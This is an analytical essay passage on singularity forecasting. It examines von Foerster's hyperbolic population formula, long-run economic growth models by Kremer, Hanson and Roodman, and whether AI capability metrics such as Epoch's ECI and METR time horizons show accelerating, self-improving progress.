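The paper's title named a particular Friday as a joke, though the formula did fit the data. The fit gave the date only to within five and a half years either way, which was too imprecise to single out a day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek".

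The paper also estimates how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the data of their own times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, while the three researchers claimed to be within about ten. But a better estimate of t* shows only where the curve leads, and population might not keep following it. Von Foerster and colleagues acknowledged this in their subtitle, where they made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

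### When population left the curve

The table compares the formula with later counts. The figures up to 1990 and the growth rates up to the 1980s come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993). Later figures and rates are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, actual |
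|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | – | – |

For three decades after 1960, world population was higher than von Foerster's formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. He says population began to fall short of it in about 1993. By 2020, the formula gave 3.4 times the actual population.

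The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and was clearly below the formula's rate in the 1980s. Total population did not fall behind the formula until about a quarter of a century after it stopped accelerating as a hyperbola requires, because the total still included the unusually fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Since 1980, the world has added between 0.8 and 0.9 billion people every decade, which is close to linear growth.

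UA.News and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian article from shortly before the date, both wrongly describe the growth in the model as exponential. An exponential model would have made a far better forecast. If someone in 1960 had assumed that population would keep growing at the 1950s rate of 1.8% a year, they would have forecast 10.2 billion people for November 2026, about a quarter above the true figure of roughly 8.3 billion. Assuming a constant increase of 50 million people a year, as in the 1950s, would have given 6.4 billion, about a quarter too low.

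It was already foreseeable in 1960 that the formula had to fail well before 2026. Few populations have grown by more than 4% a year through births alone, and the formula passes that rate in 2002. Children take many years to grow up and have children, so this feedback loop has a long minimum generation time. Ord's Zeno condition therefore fails, and population could not have become infinite even with unlimited food and space.

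In 2020, the formula's forecast was still finite but badly wrong, because the formula didn't account for families having fewer children. Now that t* has passed, the formula gives no answer, but demographers still forecast population by other means. Origo reports a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall.

Johansen and Sornette's idea that a singularity foreshadows a change of regime is a little closer to what happened. The regime did change, but the change began about sixty years before t* and slowed growth. The hyperbola gave a latest possible date for the change but didn't show what the change would be.

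### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave an economic reason why population might have followed a hyperbola. Inventing something takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

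For the second half of the loop, Kremer borrowed from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until income per person falls back to a fixed level. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Extra workers on the same land add less and less, so on Kremer's figures 3% more people raise output by only 2%. Together with the better technology, that makes 3% more output for 3% more people, and income per person is back where it started. Population therefore grows about three times as fast as technology, and its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

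dN/dt = cN²

This is almost exactly von Foerster's equation. Kremer tested it on population estimates going back to one million BC, when there may have been 125,000 human ancestors. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The fitted growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the equation requires.

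Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. The table gives their population densities in about 1500, when Europeans had just renewed contact with the Americas. The last column shows what he calculated from the equation, with c chosen to match the Old World.

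| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in about 1500 | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The five regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and stone tools with handles, and Tasmania had neither boomerangs nor such tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

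That is good evidence that size helps, though a large region has other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. It's weaker evidence for the exact equation. The calculated density for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and matching the Old World requires a value of c about six times the one Kremer found in the world population record.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why growth stopped being hyperbolic. Population can't respond instantly to better technology, so once technology improves fast enough, births no longer keep up and people get richer. Richer parents tend to have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. The same feedback that had sped up population growth then slows it. But Kremer published the model three decades after growth peaked, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast.

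Von Foerster and colleagues said that holding population steady would require cutting the birth rate by about half, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments tried to reduce births, but much of the fall came from families choosing to have fewer children as more children survived.

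Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year "the singularity was cancelled". More ideas no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop between them, though he thinks AI could repair it by turning money into researchers.

### How much the ancient numbers can show

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so we can only estimate it. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps.

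Kremer's own table supports that doubt. For the year 1, von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people, while Kremer's source, a 1978 atlas of population history, gives 170 million. The formula's close fit therefore depended partly on which estimates were available in 1960. The growth rates are a bigger problem for the hyperbolic account. Between 1000 BC and 200 BC, population tripled from 50 to 150 million, growing by about 0.14% a year. Between AD 1 and 1000, it grew from 170 to 265 million, or about 0.04% a year. Population was roughly twice as large in the second period but grew only a third as fast. Plagues and wars may explain some of the slowdown, but on a smooth hyperbola the growth rate would have risen.

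Over longer periods the acceleration is hard to dispute. Kremer puts population growth below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, at 0.037% from then until the year 1, and at 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. He notes that errors in the earliest figures may be proportionally large, but growth was so slow that the absolute errors in its rate must be small. If population had grown by 0.1% a year for the whole 190,000 years before farming, it would have multiplied by a number with more than 80 digits.

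So the growth rate did rise over the long run, but this doesn't show that it rose along a hyperbola.

### Exponential growth with breaks

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead modeled history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His preferred version has three periods. He fitted the model to 54 estimates of total world output over two million years, most of them from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from population.

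| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson found that the transition to industry was very gradual, which is why its date looks strange. In 2000 the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, a rate he took to reflect a mixture of the old mode and the new one. The change from hunting to farming was much sharper, perhaps because hunting and farming competed for the same land and workers.

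Two exponentials with different growth rates are enough to produce a break of this kind. Suppose an old sector has an output of 1,000 and doubles every 900 years, while a new one has an output of 1 and doubles every 15 years. At first the economy grows by less than 0.2% a year, so an observer who looks only at total output sees almost no change. The new sector catches up after 152 years. Its share of output rises from 10% to 90% in about 97 years, which would seem sudden to someone used to 900-year doublings, and growth ends up at 4.7% a year.

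Neither sector ever accelerated. A forecaster could have predicted when the break would come by measuring the small sector, but not by extrapolating the curve for the whole economy, however accurately she knew it.

Hanson's curves fit better than the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. A simple sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the hyperbola. But the sum has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect the sum to fit better.

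Hanson later looked for independent evidence in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that growth should have sped up smoothly between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the "creative explosion" that many archaeologists had placed about 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a separate revolution 50,000 years ago, but they don't favour Hanson's modes over a hyperbola, because hyperbolic growth would also have been gradual then.

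If the next mode differs from industry as much as earlier modes differed from those before them, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but it comes from only three earlier changes. He had even less evidence for when the next mode would begin. If industry brought as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he had finished the paper. The blog post allows "a century or so" for it to arrive, and a commenter there objected that most readers will die before anyone can check the prediction.

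If faster growth modes kept arriving forever, each lasting about a hundredth as long as the last, they would fit into a finite time. After farming's several thousand years, the next modes would last several decades, then several months, then a few days. Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and asked only whether there might be one more mode.

### A hyperbola with chance in it

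A plain hyperbola leaves no room for luck, but an epidemic could have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore added random shocks at every moment:

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s is a constant, and δ covers steady losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge. B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. Using estimates of output since 10,000 BC, Roodman found that B was about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. This gives an exponent p of 1.55, well above the threshold of 1 for a singularity.

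When the model starts from the economy's size in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of its possible futures. The standard error of 8 years measures the uncertainty in Roodman's estimate of that median year, not the spread of possible futures around it. With other choices of data, the median was 2041 or 2060. The estimated probability that output never becomes infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

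That last figure isn't a probability about the real world, because it depends on the equation being right, and the equation gives odd results elsewhere. When Roodman included data from the last million years, the model gave human ancestors a 98% chance of never reaching an explosion, yet an explosion was virtually certain when starting from 2019. He suggests that people may have been lucky, or that the model is missing a lot, "which surely it is".

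Roodman tested whether the poor quality of ancient data mattered by raising and lowering all the figures, changing the oldest by a factor of 2.7. The middle date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Because he changed all the figures in the same direction, this tests for a general bias but not for errors that would hide separate jumps. His income figures for most dates before 1500 are also partly guesswork. He filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so his series shows income dropping slightly after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

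Recent growth has been slower than a hyperbola predicts. A hyperbola with Roodman's B and a singularity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, and Hanson's preferred curve implies about 5.5% for 2020. By Roodman's own figures, the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7% growth a year. By 2026 the hyperbola requires nearly 9%, while the world economy has been growing by about 3%.

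Roodman thinks the result shows that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might grow enormously or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he built a model in which output feeds back into everything that produces it, steady growth almost never occurred unless he assumed it from the start. That is a reason to distrust forecasts of permanent 2% growth, but it is little help in predicting when growth will change or in which direction.

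### Two centuries without acceleration

Since 1820, income per person in the United States has grown very steadily, by an average of 1.7% a year, even though the country's population and technology have changed enormously. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century but did not rise comparably in the twentieth. If economies always grew faster as they got larger, the richest countries should be growing faster by now.

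In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity driven by computing was not near, after looking for early signs such as faster productivity growth. His data predate today's AI systems.

Other economists doubt that productivity grows even exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that it rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and say that the additive model gives useful long-term forecasts while the exponential model does not.

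Over longer periods, Philippon's productivity curve is a series of straight lines that become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, productivity accelerated around those dates but not between them. His results concern only productivity, and total output also depends on how many people work and how much equipment they have.

Whether growth appears to accelerate depends on what is measured, as it does for chess programs. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) proposes a model in which people introduce a constant number of new goods each year, so a count of new goods would show no acceleration. Output measured in the national accounts can still grow exponentially as the prices and quantities of those goods change after they appear.

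Modis, the physicist who criticised Kurzweil's milestones, has long argued that trends that look exponential are the early parts of S-curves, which level off as they approach a limit. World population since the 1960s looks like the upper half of an S-curve. But the percentage growth rate on a standard S-curve falls from the start, so a single S-curve can't explain why population growth sped up for thousands of years. A series of them could, if each began before the last had levelled off, but then a forecaster must know whether another is about to start.

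## AI progress as a test: which curve it follows and how well it was forecast

Recent AI is the nearest thing to a test of whether machines doing the research that improves machines produces hyperbolic growth, and of whether people can foresee where it leads. Several AI companies are trying to create this feedback loop, which Good and Solomonoff described. Progress in AI can also be tracked closely, because companies release a new model every few weeks and other people soon test it, whereas estimates of ancient output are few and rough.

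### A straight line with a bend in it

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Another edition of the index gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, so small differences in score mean little.

The best score began rising faster between those dates, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Sorting the models by type instead of date gives a similar result. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024.

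Each extra point on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of solving a given test question by a fixed factor, much as an extra Elo point does for a chess player's odds of winning. A straight line on the index, such as a steady 15 points a year, is therefore exponential growth in the model's odds, and the change in 2024 was a switch to a faster exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then repeated the test with one more AI model added to the record. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to write working code. The best predictor on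 the first three was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, while the best on WeirdML was a single straight line.

The researchers who drew the pair of lines had an advantage over any forecaster at the time, because they already knew that reasoning models had arrived and mattered. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so a gentle, continuous acceleration is still possible, but none of the results favors a hyperbola in particular.

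A small change in where the series is split can change whether AI progress appears to have accelerated. The record on the ECI rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 15.8 a year from GPT-5 to Astra, which is almost the same pace. Splitting the series instead at GPT-5 Pro, which had added only 0.3 points to the record by October 2025, gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.4 after, an acceleration of 44%.

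### Shrinking doubling times

At first glance, METR's time horizons show the kind of shrinking doubling times that Heylighen wrote about. In figures METR (2026) published in January, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

However, these periods overlap, so a single change of pace can produce such a sequence. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months for the next two years. The doubling time changed only once, but its average falls from 5.1 months when measured from the start of 2019 to 3.7 from the start of 2023 and 3 from the start of 2024.

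A plain hyperbola, with p = 2, fits badly. On such a curve, the time left before the horizon becomes infinite is one divided by the growth rate, so a doubling time of 89 days leaves about 128 days. The newest model in METR's January table, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025, so the horizon should have become infinite by about the start of April 2026, but it did not. This check does not rule out an exponent closer to 1, because with p = 1.1 the horizon would become infinite three and a half years after that release.

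A curve like that differs from an exponential mainly in its latest values, which METR measures least reliably. By the spring of 2026 the best models had horizons near 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a skilled person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its horizon depends on a handful of failures and on estimates of how long people would have needed.

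The uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates was already large at five hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, which covers two doublings, or about six months of progress. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Mostly because of such changes, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

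An interval that wide can include very different curves, as the table shows. Both curves start at 1, and their first doubling takes four months. One keeps doubling every four months, while each doubling of the other takes 10% less time than the one before, so it doubles infinitely many times within 40 months.

| Months | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
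| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 23 | 51 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 7,400 |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite | – |

After a year, the hyperbolic curve is only about 30% above the exponential. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of more than four, and the gap between the curves takes almost two years to grow that large.

METR released longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) repeats a summary from *MIT Technology Review* that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment.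 For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Two figures from the update are available only second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites *The Information* for the claims that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The figures are consistent with each other and with the older record. If a working week is 40 hours, going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to a week in thirteen months means one doubling every 112 days, or about 3.7 months. That is slower than the 89 days METR had measured in January. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed, but there is no sign in it that the doubling time is still shrinking. The simplest account of both the ECI and the time horizons is a single switch to a faster exponential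 some time in 2024.

### How strong the loop is

Measuring the feedback loop directly might give earlier warning than waiting for the curve to bend. In the growth theory that Ord takes from Jones, the pace of new ideas is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is research labour and A is the level of technology. If AI supplies the labour, software's growth rate rises as software improves when λ is larger than β.

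Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but history gives a way to estimate their ratio. Dividing the formula by A shows that the growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If that growth rate has stayed roughly constant, the benefit from extra researchers must have just cancelled the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology, or

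λ/β = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of research effort)

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, Althoff and other economists (2026) use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. Research effort at the leading companies has also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 1, which is the threshold.

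Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The yearly gain in efficiency may be as low as 1.5-fold for small models or as high as tenfold, which gives ratios from 0.4 to 2.1 if research effort triples. Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold gain gives 1.6. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied similar data in 2025 and, as Cunningham and colleagues report, estimated that software progress doesn't sustain itself without additional feedback, such as AI joining the researchers. The range from 0.4 to 2.1 is too wide to show whether it would sustain itself with that feedback.

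AI does not yet do all the research, so the present strength of the loop also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three links:

- the return to research, which is the ratio above, taken as 1
- how much more productive research becomes for each extra point on the ECI
- how far the ECI rises when algorithms become more efficient, which is about 7 points for each tripling, or 6.5 in the units of their equation

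Progress can keep accelerating without more people or computers if the product is greater than 1. The middle link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues base the actual figure on reports from Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be strengthening.

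Much of the evidence for that strengthening is also self-reported. Anthropic says the amount of code each of its engineers merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also judged that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. All of these figures could rise a lot without research speeding up as much, since more code does not always mean more discoveries. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, but these were also the workers' own estimates.

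### What a doubled pace would mean

In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic, where its researchers had worked from August to October with access to staff interviews, information about model training, and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. With much less confidence, it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

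Readers have to take a lot of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The 1.9-times speed-up was also measured on Anthropic's own index. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that this figure compares two rates of progress on a set of tests and does not measure how much time a research team saves.

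The public ECI scores allow a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it rose 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period is extended to 1 September, when Fable 5 was still Anthropic's best model on the list, the ratio falls to 1.3. Some of the gain was catching up, since Anthropic started the second period three points behind OpenAI and finished it slightly ahead. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the frontier speeds up much less.

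A feedback loop that is too weak to run away can still double the pace of progress. If the product x of the loop's three links is below 1, progress settles at 1/(1 − x) times the rate it would have had without AI, so a product of 0.5 doubles the rate. The 9% per point from Anthropic's survey corresponds to a product of about 0.6, which makes progress 2.5 times as fast. METR's central figures imply a product of about 0.4. These calculations assume that the links have had time to reach their full effect, so a loop that is only months old may be stronger than its results so far suggest.

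While the product is rising, progress accelerates and growth is faster than exponential. This could continue for years even if the product stays below 1. A record of accelerating progress is therefore weak evidence for a coming singularity, even in a continuous model. In Ord's model, even a product above 1 would not be enough for a singularity, because the generation times would also have to shrink towards zero.

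The averages could also hide a recent change. In informal polls in October 2026, some Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. If the estimates were right, the rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% threshold, provided it happened over a gain of fewer than eight points on the ECI.

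### Computing power as a brake

The loop may weaken as easily as it strengthens. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. If a good idea is of little use until it is tested, a million artificial researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how far more of the first can make up for a shortage of the second, but their results were inconclusive.

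Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress depends on computing power in another way: past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that pattern continues, a better algorithm may bring little benefit until someone builds the computers to exploit it. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to be able to do large runs, and would have looked for other kinds if computing power had been fixed.

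They expect some of AI's contributions to come in "growth spurts". If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, progress would look explosive for a while and then stall. The remaining processes would limit it, much like the one step nobody can speed up in Thorstad's example of a program.

Money may loosen these limits, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. When the model includes this feedback, the strengths of the loops add up, so if the software loop contributes 0.6, the economic loops need to contribute another 0.4 for acceleration to sustain itself. Nobody has yet reliably estimated the strengths of these loops. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the obstacles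 had changed several times.

### Forecasts that were too low and too high

Forecasters have underestimated AI on several tests. An expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026, but models reached 33%.

Forecasters were even further off about how well models work when they cannot write out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models working this way would manage 7-minute tasks by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. The full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

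People close to the research were surprised too. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The METR team that went into Anthropic had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, erred the other way by forecasting progress that was too fast. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves explosively. The project later compared the scenario with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, then at about 75% in a subsequent update. At 75% of the pace, a development forecast to take 24 months would take 32.

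By November 2026, commentators disagreed even about whether events were ahead of or behind the *AI 2027* forecast. thezvi held that the speed-up at Anthropic put them several months ahead. In the same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they were falling further behind. He used OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, which showed that the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

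Both could be right, since one describes improvement on tests with checkable answers and the other describes success at the messy work of a company. Naam argues that tests select for clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. His criticism fits METR's finding that models do worse when the work needs judgment. Cunningham and colleagues' model also allows for this split, since AI's progress could accelerate in improving algorithms but not in most of the work that people pay for.

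Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, have moved their date for "weakly general AI" later, though test scores kept rising. To qualify, a single system must pass a fixed list of tests, so the date can slip because nobody has built a system for that list. The later date is a poor measure of whether progress in general has disappointed the forecasters.

Extending a straight line predicted progress better than most of these forecasts, at least over a short period. The line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives an ECI of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. Astra scored 167, about six weeks ahead of the line. Extending the line for the older kind of model instead gives about 145, 22 points too low. Almost all of that error comes from missing the change of pace in 2024, and hyperbolic growth isn't needed to explain any of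 it.

Forecasts of such a change are harder to score. In a study METR ran in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. Even if the change happens, we can't tell from one event which estimate was better judged.

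### Has faster progress made the errors bigger?

The weather analogy suggested that forecasts go out of date sooner when progress is faster. The record of AI forecasts so far neither confirms nor refutes this. The forecasts cover different quantities over different periods, and many were made after the pace changed, so they provide little basis for comparison.

The ECI allows one small comparison, which suggests that faster progress does not bring bigger errors. In mid-June 2024, the 90% interval around the line for older models was 10.8 points wide, equal to about 20 months of progress at their pace. At the end of July 2025, the interval for reasoning models was 6.1 points wide, or about five months of progress at their faster pace. Progress was more regular in the faster period, but the older models' scores are themselves less certain. Epoch AI also drew both lines afterwards, so the intervals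 show how well each line fits past scores, not how well anyone predicted them.

A proper comparison would need the same people to forecast the same measures one year ahead, every year from well before 2024 until well after it. It would also need to score their errors in both points and months, because a forecaster who is always three months behind events misses by twice as many points when the pace doubles, even though her timing is no worse. If her errors also grew in months, faster progress would be making the future harder to foresee. The measures would have to include work that computers cannot grade. They would also need enough hard tasks to remain useful as AI improves, which METR's first two suites did not have.
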